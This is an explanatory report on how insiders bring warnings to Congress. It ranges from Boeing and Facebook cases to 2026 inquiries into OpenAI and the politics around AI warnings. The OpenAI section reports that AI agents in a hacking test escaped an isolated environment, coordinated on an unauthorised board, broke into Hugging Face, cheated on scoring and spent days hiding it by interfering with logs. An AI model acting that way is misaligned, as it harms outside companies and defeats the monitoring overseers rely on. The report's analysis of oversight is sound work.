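| Pierson: unsafe pace at the 737 factory | House, December 2019 | FAA head promised to investigate | 2020 aircraft certification law | 18 months from first warning to hearing, 12 more to the law | Had already retired; later ran an aviation safety foundation |
| Salehpour: gaps and excessive force on the 787 | Senate, April 2024 | FAA investigated; report unpublished in June 2025 | None | 3 years from first warning to hearing | Alleged threats and a forced transfer; apparently still at Boeing |
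| Haugen: Facebook's research on its own harms | Senate, October 2021 | No known SEC case; states sued in 2023 | Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate only | 3 weeks from first news stories to hearing, 34 months to the Senate vote | Had already left; no known lawsuit |
| Zatko: weak security at Twitter | Senate, September 2022 | None publicly known | None | 2 months from complaints to hearing | Dismissed before he complained; settled for about $7 million |
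| Béjar: teenagers' experiences on Instagram | Senate, November 2023 | States had sued two weeks earlier | Added support for the same bill | 25 months from email to hearing | Had already left; still tests Instagram's safety features |
| Sattizahn and Savage: research on children in virtual reality | Senate, September 2025 | None known by early 2026 | None | 1 day from first news stories to hearing | Both had already left |

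Pierson's case was the only one that led to a federal law and the only one in which hundreds of people had already died. The aviation cases moved slowly at first because Pierson and Salehpour spent months or years trying to persuade Boeing. The technology insiders usually reached a hearing soon after a newspaper published their documents.

### Disclosures that never reach a hearing

These cases are famous because they reached a hearing, so an insider who has heard only of them could easily overestimate her chance of being called to testify. The Senate's earlier inquiry into the FAA, under Republican Roger Wicker, received disclosures from more than 50 whistleblowers, according to Transportation Today's *Sen. Wicker releases FAA Investigation Report*. The Commerce Committee's 2021 report names seven. Many of the others may have had good reasons to stay anonymous, and staff may have used their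 information without naming them.

Insiders who testify also differ from those who do not. Whistleblower Aid, a legal non-profit, helped Haugen, Zatko and the virtual-reality researchers. Most of the witnesses had documents, and most no longer worked for the company. An employee who has only her memory of a meeting, or who cannot risk losing her visa, is less likely to appear in a table like this one.

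The famous cases can also make Congress look less useful than it is. If a call from a congressional aide persuades a company to fix a fault quietly, there may never be a hearing or a news story. Nobody knows how often this happens, because neither chamber publishes figures on the outcomes of the disclosures it receives.

### Do hearings change anything?

Political scientists have studied this question mainly for government agencies. In *Congress in the Administrative State* (2018), Brian Feinstein found that agency failings that drew an oversight hearing were less likely to recur than similar failings that drew none. Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler found in *Investigating the President* (2016) that investigations lowered presidents' approval ratings and sometimes led to changes in policy.

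These results may not apply to companies, whose budgets Congress does not control, but they suggest one way a regulator helps an insider. A senator cannot order Boeing to shim a gap but can press the FAA to give that order. When Haugen testified, no agency had similar power over Instagram's design.

Some evidence suggests that whistleblowing changes companies even without Congress. Jaron Wilde (2017) studied firms whose employees had filed retaliation complaints with the Labor Department after reporting financial misconduct. In the following years, those firms became less likely to misstate their accounts than comparable firms. Accounting has detailed rules and outside auditors, so improvements are easier to require and measure there than in a social network or an AI model.

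Whistleblowers' careers often suffer. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had been given significantly different duties. The sample includes only frauds that came to light, so it also has a selection problem.

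## The 2026 congressional inquiries into OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI said its agents were responsible.

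Members of Congress began their inquiries in response to these public statements, not a whistleblower's report. They wanted to know what OpenAI's managers had known before the breach, and the company's employees were best placed to tell them.

### Letters from the House

On 29 July, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for a hearing, according to Common Dreams' *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm*. He could not convene one because his party was in the minority. Two days later, Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its ranking Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter, which the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published, set no deadline. It is unclear whether OpenAI gave the briefing.

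On 10 August, Casar and 28 other House Democrats sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 23 questions and asked him to publish the logs of the incident by 24 August (Office of Representative Greg Casar, 2026). They asked how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission and whether the company had been monitoring the agents. In question 6, they asked whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned that such an incident could happen.

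OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" in a second letter two days later. He wrote that OpenAI had pointed him to a conference talk, a blog post, technical reports and an assessment by METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits whose researchers had spent six days at OpenAI under supervision. He listed nine subjects on which he still had no full answer, including reported cases in which someone had disconnected monitoring during earlier tests. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had provided some of the logs, but Casar wrote that the company had failed to release them.

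By his second letter, Casar had learned from published reports that agents first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May, that its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the tests continued each time. He still did not know who had seen the alerts or why nobody had stopped the tests. He asked for full answers by 15 September, but OpenAI is not known to have sent them. Anthropic had answered a similar letter about its own security lapses, and Casar judged that reply insufficient too, according to the Office of Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

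### Hawley's inquiry and two other senators' letters

On 9 September Josh Hawley opened an investigation as chairman of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee responsible for disaster management. In a six-page letter, he asked OpenAI 16 questions and gave it until 1 October to answer. He also requested source code, logs, internal communications, incident records and the company's agreements with its outside investigators.

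Hawley accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents were "exhibiting rogue behavior" and letting the tests continue. MeriTalk points out that the METR assessment he relied on did not establish when OpenAI learned of the behaviour. An automated alert does not prove that a manager read it or understood what the agents were doing. To support the accusation, Hawley needed internal messages or an account from an employee who had been there.

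Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman on the same day, as an individual senator, and asked for answers by 24 September. Blumenthal (2026) was concerned that OpenAI had restricted METR and Redwood's access, and that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor. Two of his points came from OpenAI staff, although he does not mention speaking to any. He quoted an unnamed employee who told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and he cited a public post about Astra by Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered him.

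Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models' safety. This request could have been useful even if OpenAI refused to tell Congress anything, because those agencies have technical staff that a senator's office lacks. In a response to the senators' inquiries carried by Scripps News, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had investigated extensively and had already published a detailed report on what happened and what it was changing.

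### The hearing on 30 September

On 30 September, Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on AI agent attacks. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. Altman could decline without penalty because the invitation was not a subpoena.

METR's president, Chris Painter, was the witness closest to the events. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test, and that agents found ways to cheat and then spent days hiding it, partly by trying to interfere with logs. He called the attack on Hugging Face an "offshoot" of this larger effort. Through him the senators received some inside information, but only from the internal records that OpenAI had let METR examine. METR had concentrated on one week in July.

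Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign the company's exit agreement, also testified. He had left more than two years before the breach, so he could warn about where AI development was heading but could not describe the failed test firsthand. No current OpenAI employee appears in Liu's account of the hearing.

Andy Kim, the subcommittee's ranking Democrat, worried that policymakers did not know how many such incidents had happened, because companies might never report them. Employees could tell Congress about those incidents. Without knowing of a specific incident, Congress can only ask a company to list everything that went wrong, as Casar and Blumenthal did.

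The hearing took place a day before Hawley's deadline for documents, so the senators probably did not have them when they questioned the witnesses. OpenAI is not known to have published answers to his 16 questions since then, and no subpoena to the company is publicly known. OpenAI may have given the subcommittee records privately, as companies often do. Mother Jones doubted from the start that OpenAI would comply, and described the inquiry as a concession to public anger rather than a step towards regulation.

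### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts that the company also said their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, and later cited another breach of trust that the researchers had not mentioned.

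The researchers called these reasons a pretext. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He said he had never shared the company's intellectual property. In an open letter, the three said that they had coordinated with board members and top executives on their outside contacts, and that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive email (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

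The reported contact was with an outside safety researcher, not with Congress. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the three employees' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt worked at the time for Redwood, one of the two groups that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records. Some contact with him is therefore unsurprising, but the permission does not show that OpenAI had approved everything the employees told him. Outsiders cannot tell which side is right without seeing the messages.

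The phone check also matters to insiders who contact Congress. House staff use Signal too, and a phone may still show whom someone messaged after the messages disappear. An employee whose company can inspect her phone should ask a lawyer to make the first contact with a congressional office.

### Would a report to a committee have protected them?

None of the three is known to have reported anything to Congress. Their reported contact with Greenblatt had little legal protection, because the whistleblower laws that cover disclosures to Congress do not cover disclosures to a private research group. The pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not change that, since its list of recipients also leaves out independent researchers.

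A report to Hawley's subcommittee would have put them in a better position under California law. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code gives the clearest protection when a public body is already investigating, and Hawley had opened his inquiry about three weeks before the dismissals. An employee with evidence about the breach could have argued that she was reporting illegal access to another company's computers, and Blumenthal had already written that the break-ins "could be considered a federal crime". The burden of proof would have been much the same as under Sarbanes-Oxley.

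The same report to Casar's office would have been riskier. No committee inquiry backed him, so the employee would have had to rely on the uncertain argument that his office was a "government agency".

Protection would also depend on what the employee reported. Releasing a model whose reasoning is hard to monitor may not be illegal, so section 1102.5 might not cover a warning about Astra. SB 53 might have protected the employee instead if OpenAI had ignored its published safety framework. Casar's August letter alleged that OpenAI had released a model in February without safeguards its framework prescribed, because the company considered the model incapable of working alone for long periods. A safety employee with evidence of this could have reported it to California's attorney general as well as to Congress.

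At the federal level, Sarbanes-Oxley would probably not have helped, because OpenAI was not a listed company. The defense contractor law might have applied through OpenAI's military work, but a report that did not concern a contract would have had to describe a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A break-in at a software company fits that standard less well than an attack on a hospital or water system would.

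A protected report to a committee would not have excused a separate breach of company policy. OpenAI could still have dismissed the three employees over the chats with Greenblatt if it could prove it would have done so without the report. They would have gained a legal claim and a better chance of winning it, but they could have lost their jobs while the case went on.

### The employees' warnings and Casar's October letter

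On 29 October, Casar led a group of 20 House Democrats in sending Altman 11 more sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to keep the company's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

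The letter also raised warnings that the *New York Times* had reported. Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the letter, the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to ship the models on time. The employees' concern, as the letter describes it, involved the same weakness that members of Congress investigated after the breach.

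In question 6 of his August letter, Casar had asked OpenAI directly about internal warnings. In October the lawmakers wrote that the company had not mentioned these two warnings in its 31 August reply. Casar had also left internal warnings off his 2 September list of unanswered questions. He may have had no reason to single out that question until the newspaper reported what the employees had said.

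If either employee had gone to his office in August, the office could have asked for the emails in which they raised the problem and the executives' replies. OpenAI would have found such a precise request harder to answer with a published technical report. But few people had given the warning, so the request could have revealed which employee had come forward. To protect the employee, the office might have had to ask for all internal warnings about monitoring over a longer period.

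OpenAI faced little legal risk in leaving the warnings out of its reply to Casar, because he was not acting for a committee. The same omission in a reply to Hawley's subcommittee could be more serious, as BP's guilty plea over the Deepwater Horizon leak shows. Prosecutors would still have to prove that OpenAI had acted corruptly.

On the day Casar sent the October letter, OpenAI said its new monitoring system had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the Hugging Face incident. This somewhat supports the two employees, because it suggests that better monitoring could have caught the agents in time. But OpenAI ran the replay itself and knew what had happened, so the result does not show how the system would have performed in July.

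OpenAI is not known to have replied by 13 November, and no reply had become public by early December. The company may consider the dismissals a private personnel matter, and these members cannot compel it to discuss them.

### The tools Congress has and who controls them

Any member of Congress can send a company a letter or ask it for documents. Complying is voluntary, although a request from a committee chair carries an implied threat of a subpoena. Most of the letters to OpenAI came from members of the minority party and carried no such threat.

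Hawley was in the majority, but most Senate chairs cannot issue subpoenas alone, so he would probably have needed Kim's consent or a vote. Kim had voiced similar concerns at the hearing, so he might have consented. Hawley will lose the chair in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate, and the new chair will decide whether to continue the inquiry.

A deposition is formal questioning under oath, usually by staff lawyers and behind closed doors. House rules let most committee chairs order one after consulting the ranking member, while Senate practice depends on the committee. A deposition suits technical subjects better than a hearing, where each senator has only a few minutes. Committees can also question witnesses privately without a formal deposition.

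The inquiry into how Nvidia's restricted AI chips reached China shows the value of private questioning. In early December, the leaders of two House committees privately questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his general counsel the next day. Lawmakers said the lawyer contradicted Huang and disclosed a job request that Huang had not mentioned, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). In the same way, a committee could question OpenAI's executives and the two employees who had warned them, then compare their accounts.

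The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public that week. At the end of the hearing, its members approved, with no audible dissent, a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he failed to appear on 17 December (Daily Sabah's *Remarkable grilling*). The committee's Republican chair and senior Democrat both pressed Huang hard. OpenAI has not yet faced a committee as united and determined.

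A referral is useful when another body has powers that Congress lacks. The SEC can investigate whether a company misled investors, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) whether it deceived customers, and the Justice Department whether anyone committed a crime. A criminal case over the breach would be difficult. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told Hawley's subcommittee that criminal laws traditionally require proof of human intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acts on its own. An employee's evidence of what managers knew could make intent easier to prove.

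Members who want an audit would normally turn to the Government Accountability Office. It has better access to federal agencies than to private developers, so it could more easily examine how those agencies check the AI they buy from OpenAI. Congress can also attach conditions to that spending, such as barring the Defense Department from buying models from a developer that conceals security incidents. The appropriations committees draft most such conditions, but both chambers must pass them and the president normally has to sign them.

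Legislation needs the same agreement. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would require developers of advanced AI to give the Energy Department information about their systems before deploying them, according to *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2026). In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a stricter bill, with Casar as the House sponsor, that would ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules.

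| Tool | Who controls it | Use in the OpenAI inquiries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Casar, Hawley, Blumenthal and Van Hollen; Ogles and Ramirez asked for a briefing | An incomplete reply to Casar and a short statement to the press about the senators' requests |
| Document request | Any member can ask | Casar asked for logs, Hawley for a wide range of records | Casar says OpenAI failed to release the logs; no public response to Hawley |
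| Subpoena | The chair, sometimes with the ranking member or a committee vote | None publicly known | None |
| Deposition | Usually the committee chair | None publicly known | None |
| Hearing | The committee or subcommittee chair | Hawley's, on 30 September | Evidence from outside experts; Altman declined |
| Referral to the FTC, SEC or Justice Department | Any member or committee can ask; the agency decides | None publicly known | None |
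| Audit request | Mainly committee leaders; the Government Accountability Office decides how to do the work | None publicly known | None |
| Funding condition | Both chambers and the president | None publicly known | None |
| Legislation | Both chambers and the president | The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the Sanders-Casar bill | Neither has become law |

Minority members also tried to persuade the majority to use its powers. *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026), from Representative Greg Casar's office, describes a letter asking House Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. No such hearing with Altman is known to have followed.

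### Action outside Congress

In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Casar had been asking OpenAI for a count of such incidents since August. California will have to prove its allegation of 80 incidents, but as a party to a lawsuit it can demand documents and testimony, and a court can enforce those demands.

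OpenAI then announced agreements that give four outside organisations, including METR, extensive access to its models and internal systems. The dismissed researchers had feared the company would use their case as an excuse to end its work with METR, so this addresses part of their concern. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under a White House accord. Members of Congress had also pressed for independent scrutiny, but it is unclear how much their letters contributed to the agreements.

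Late that month, Axios reported warnings from employees at OpenAI and Anthropic that some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Casar responded that the public deserved to "hear directly from these employees", according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, objected to waiting until the following year to act. Until the new Congress begins in January, Democrats can meet these employees privately, but would normally need a Republican chair's help to protect them with a friendly subpoena.

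## Party politics and Jacob Coxon's warning

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

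Within days of Coxon's warning, members of both parties called for new laws, and within a week President Trump called efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy". An insider considering going to Congress has to ask whether politicians would support her warning or turn it into a party dispute.

### A warning to the public

Coxon wrote for the public and other researchers rather than a congressional committee, and he did not ask Congress to investigate any particular incident. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries most of his thread, which he ends by urging people inside the laboratories to consider demanding different conditions. He thought American companies could agree on a slower pace, and that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

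Coxon is not known to have testified to Congress since. On 5 October he testified to the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that they could be subpoenaed. Five days earlier, Sam Altman had stayed away from a Senate hearing to which he had been invited but not subpoenaed.

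Supporters and critics both call Coxon a whistleblower, but he rejects the label. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he says he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what AI researchers discuss privately. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not have covered his posts, because it does not protect disclosures to the public. His forecast might also have been too general to count as a "substantial and specific danger". He first raised his concerns with his managers at Anthropic, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. The bill could protect a report like that if it described a specific enough danger. Coxon also gave up his equity when he left, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

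Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* adds that Hubinger considered current models relatively low-risk but worried about future ones. His support is good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs accurately, but much weaker evidence that those beliefs are correct.

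### How the parties responded

Democrats led the calls for new rules, joined by a smaller number of Republicans, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. The Democrats included Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the committee that funds federal agencies, and two possible presidential candidates, Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly. Representative Ted Lieu used the occasion to promote a bipartisan "AI Kill Switch Bill". Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, wanted to ban superintelligent AI.

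Among Republicans, Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked the House speaker to call a special session on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, called Coxon's thread "highly concerning" on television. CNA reported that Cruz was working on a bill with John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The bill would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that pose a catastrophic risk, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

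The News International credits Coxon with bringing the three senators together. But Thune had said in July that he had been working on the legislation "for quite a while", so Coxon probably added urgency to an existing project. Cruz's support was notable because he had spent much of the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI. Congress is not known to have passed any of these proposals.

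Trump replied on 14 September, two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) reports that he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Vice-President JD Vance thought the companies' requests for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". The conservative site RedState's *Trump* (2026) quotes another part of Trump's post, which ended with a warning to "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". The post changed no law, but an employee deciding whether to call a senator might well take it as a threat.

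Other critics focused on how Coxon had become famous. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, pointed out that the *Wall Street Journal* had published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, so someone must have briefed the newspaper. Sacks also asked what new evidence Coxon had brought. *Follow the Power*, a pro-Sacks opinion newsletter by amuse on X, notes that when WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, Coxon answered "No, not yet."

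The news site Pirate Wires then reported that a communications firm with clients in AI safety had helped arrange Coxon's media appearances. A Fox News presenter had asked Coxon whether he had worked with third parties, and he had answered "Not at all", according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) called the campaign orchestrated but thought Coxon's fears were sincere.

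Sacks's question about evidence is fair, because Coxon offered a forecast and described his colleagues' opinions. Whether a publicist helped him has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. But if the Pirate Wires report is right, denying the help hurt Coxon's credibility more than accepting it did.

### Four ways party politics can damage a warning

The public and other members of Congress may judge a warning by the party of the politician who promotes it. An engineer's report about a faulty safety test could seem like a Democratic cause if only Democrats hold press conferences about it, even if the engineer votes Republican.

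Politicians may also use only the facts that suit their campaigns. AI was a difficult subject for Republicans before the midterm elections. When Amodei published his essay, Rahm Emanuel, a former Democratic congressman, used it to accuse Trump of having "nodded off". Such an attack leaves little room for qualifications a researcher would want to include, such as Hubinger's view that current models are relatively low-risk.

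Opponents can make the insider's motives the issue, as they did with Coxon. This is easier when the insider asks people to trust her judgement than when she has test results that others can check.

Finally, an inquiry can lapse when control of a chamber changes, as the House tobacco investigation did in 1995.

### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

In August 2019 a CIA officer complained that President Trump had used his office to seek Ukraine's help in the next election. Officials had told the officer about a phone call in which Trump asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a leading Democratic candidate. The officer addressed the complaint to the heads of both intelligence committees, a Republican in the Senate and a Democrat in the House, and filed it with the intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson.

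Atkinson, a Trump appointee, found the complaint credible. He noted signs that the officer might favour a rival candidate but decided that they did not change his conclusion. In late September the White House released a rough transcript of the call, which confirmed that Trump had made the request about Biden, so people no longer had to rely on the officer's word for it.

Trump's defenders still attacked the officer's motives, and Adam Schiff, the House committee's Democratic chairman, made this easier. Before filing, the officer had approached one of Schiff's aides, who sensibly suggested finding a lawyer and going to the inspector general. But Schiff then said on television that "we have not spoken directly with the whistleblower". When the *New York Times* reported the contact, Republicans accused him of helping to plan the complaint. Schiff also recited an exaggerated version of the call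 at a hearing, and Trump accused him of inventing the president's words.

The House impeached Trump in December with no Republican votes. In the Senate, Mitt Romney was the only Republican who voted to convict. Those votes do not prove that Republicans rejected the facts. Senator Lamar Alexander, for example, said that House Democrats had proved the conduct and that it was inappropriate, but that voters should decide whether to remove the president.

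The officer never testified publicly. Senator Rand Paul read aloud on the Senate floor the name of the person some conservative media had identified as the whistleblower. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

### The IRS agents' testimony of 2023

Four years later, the parties' roles were reversed. Republicans controlled the House, and the disclosure concerned a Democratic president's son. Gary Shapley and Joseph Ziegler, criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), said Justice Department officials had slowed and restricted their investigation of Hunter Biden's taxes.

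Federal law normally keeps tax records secret, but people with authorised access may give them to the congressional tax committees as evidence of possible misconduct. In April 2023 Shapley's lawyer wrote to senior members of both parties. Majority and minority staff of the House Ways and Means Committee questioned the two agents in private, and in June the committee voted along party lines to publish the transcripts. The agents testified in public in July.

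Republicans presented the agents' testimony as proof that the Biden administration had protected the president's son. Democrats replied that investigators and prosecutors often disagree, and that some of the delays dated from 2020, when Trump was president. David Weiss, the Trump-appointed prosecutor leading the case, denied that anyone had blocked him. Ziegler testified that he was a Democrat, which made it harder to accuse him of partisan motives. Democrats on the committee still did not accept the agents' conclusions.

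A week after the hearing, Hunter Biden's plea agreement collapsed when a judge questioned its terms. A jury later convicted him of gun offences, and he pleaded guilty to tax charges that included felonies. His father pardoned him in December 2024. The verdict and guilty plea support the agents' view that prosecutors could have brought more serious charges, but they do not show that politics caused the delay.

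The IRS took both agents off the case in May 2023. In 2025 the Trump administration promoted them, and Shapley was acting head of the agency for a few days. How an insider fares may therefore depend on who wins the next election, whatever the quality of her evidence.

Control of the House did not change while either case was active, so neither shows whether an inquiry can survive such a change. Both cases also concerned a president or his family, so each party had an obvious side to take. A skipped safety test at an AI company has no built-in connection to a party, and senators from both parties were sympathetic to Frances Haugen's evidence about Facebook.

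### What experiments and polls show

Geoffrey Cohen tested the effect of party labels in *Party over Policy* (2003). He showed liberal and conservative students either a generous welfare plan that paid a family about $800 a month or a strict one that paid $250, and told some of them which party's legislators supported it. Students who weren't told tended to prefer the plan that matched their own ideology. Those who were told followed their party almost regardless of what the plan contained, and denied that the label had influenced them.

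John Bullock found a weaker effect in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011). In two experiments he gave people substantial detail about a health policy as well as the parties' positions on it. The details affected their opinions at least as much as the parties' positions did. If the same is true of warnings, a report with test results and dates should lose less credibility from having a partisan sponsor than a general forecast would.

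Who the sponsors are also matters. Alexandra Flores and colleagues surveyed 12,955 people in seven countries, including the United States, for *Politicians Polarize and Experts Depolarize Public Support for COVID-19 Management Policies Across Countries* (2022). Respondents rated pandemic policies that the researchers attributed to politicians on one side, to a bipartisan coalition or to nonpartisan experts. People preferred a policy when it came from their own side rather than the other, but policies from bipartisan coalitions and experts had wider support.

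These experiments concerned policies rather than whistleblowers, so polls about WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, are more relevant. Among Republicans, WikiLeaks' net rating (the percentage who liked it minus the percentage who disliked it) rose from minus 47 in a 2013 YouGov poll to plus 27 in December 2016, after it had published emails stolen from Democrats. Among Democrats, its net rating fell from minus 3 to minus 28. Other events may have contributed, but the pattern suggests that many people judge a leak by which party it hurts.

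### What members can offer

An insider who avoids Congress because of these risks also gives up the benefits of a hearing. Coxon's resignation post drew more than 170 million views without one, but few such posts do. A hearing can bring attention to an engineer with no following, and sworn testimony with documents gives reporters and regulators more to work with than a social media post.

Members can also defend a source against their own party. In October 2019 Charles Grassley said that the Ukraine whistleblower appeared to have followed the law and deserved to be heard and protected. He later supported the two IRS agents too. Such a senator is more useful to an insider than one who supports whistleblowers only when their disclosures hurt the other party.

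Democrats and Republicans in Congress have formed several partnerships on AI. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley have worked together on hearings and bills, and Grassley and Chris Coons tried to add whistleblower protections to the defense bill. Neither pair has yet got its AI proposals into law, so bipartisan support may make a warning more credible without leading to a vote.

### Ways to reduce the risk

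#### Briefing both parties' staff

An insider can ask to meet majority and minority staff together, so that both hear the same facts and neither can later claim that the other concealed them. This would probably work better for a technical fault than it did for the IRS agents, whose story was about the president's son. More people will also know who she is, so her lawyer should first agree on confidentiality with both sides. She should bring a short written account that includes the main facts against her interpretation.

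If only one party will meet her, she should keep a record of her offer to the other. She should also be open about any lawyer, campaign group or publicist who has helped her. Schiff's misleading answer about an ordinary conversation gave his opponents an argument they used for months.

#### Going to a committee

A committee has more authority than a single member and usually keeps a fuller record. If its chair and ranking member both sign the first letter to a company, the company will find it harder to dismiss the inquiry as a partisan attack. But the chair controls the hearings and most decisions about publication. The Ways and Means Committee, for example, published the agents' transcripts over the minority's objections. An insider should ask before the interview who can release the transcript.

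#### Reporting to an agency at the same time

An agency can keep a case open after an election, and its staff may be able to test a technical claim. Atkinson, a Trump appointee, also made a finding that supported the Ukraine complaint before most members of Congress had seen it. An employee of a listed company who reports to the SEC may gain further legal protection under Dodd-Frank.

The leaders of a federal agency may share the president's view of AI warnings, so a state attorney general can be a useful second recipient. California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI and does not answer to Trump. The insider should give every recipient the same account, because the company's lawyers will look for differences.

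### Committee control from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November. National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026) projected that they would hold more than 250 of the 435 House seats. When the new Congress meets in January, Democrats will chair the committees in both chambers and control most subpoenas. Hawley, Grassley and Cruz will lose their chairmanships, but they can still sponsor bills and question witnesses.

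NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reports that Robert Garcia of California is likely to chair the House Oversight Committee. He or another chair could take up Greg Casar's questions to OpenAI and subpoena the company instead of sending another letter. In the Senate, Blumenthal is an obvious candidate to lead the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which he chaired in 2024. Its chair has been able to issue subpoenas alone, including friendly ones for willing insiders.

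House subpoenas expire with the Congress that issued them, so a new House committee has to issue its own. The Senate continues from one Congress to the next, but a new chair can drop an old inquiry. An insider already talking to a Republican chair's staff should ask before January who will keep her file and whether the ranking member's staff can have a copy.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act may also get a more sympathetic committee chair. The bill stalled in the Senate labor committee, where Sanders is the senior member on the Democratic side. If he became chair, he could schedule a vote on a new version. But he also wants to ban superintelligent AI, and some Republicans might reject modest employment protections if they associate them with his ban. Keeping Grassley as lead sponsor would reduce that risk.

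Democrats will still need some Republican votes to end debate on most bills in the Senate. Trump has promised to be "Mr. Veto", and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes.

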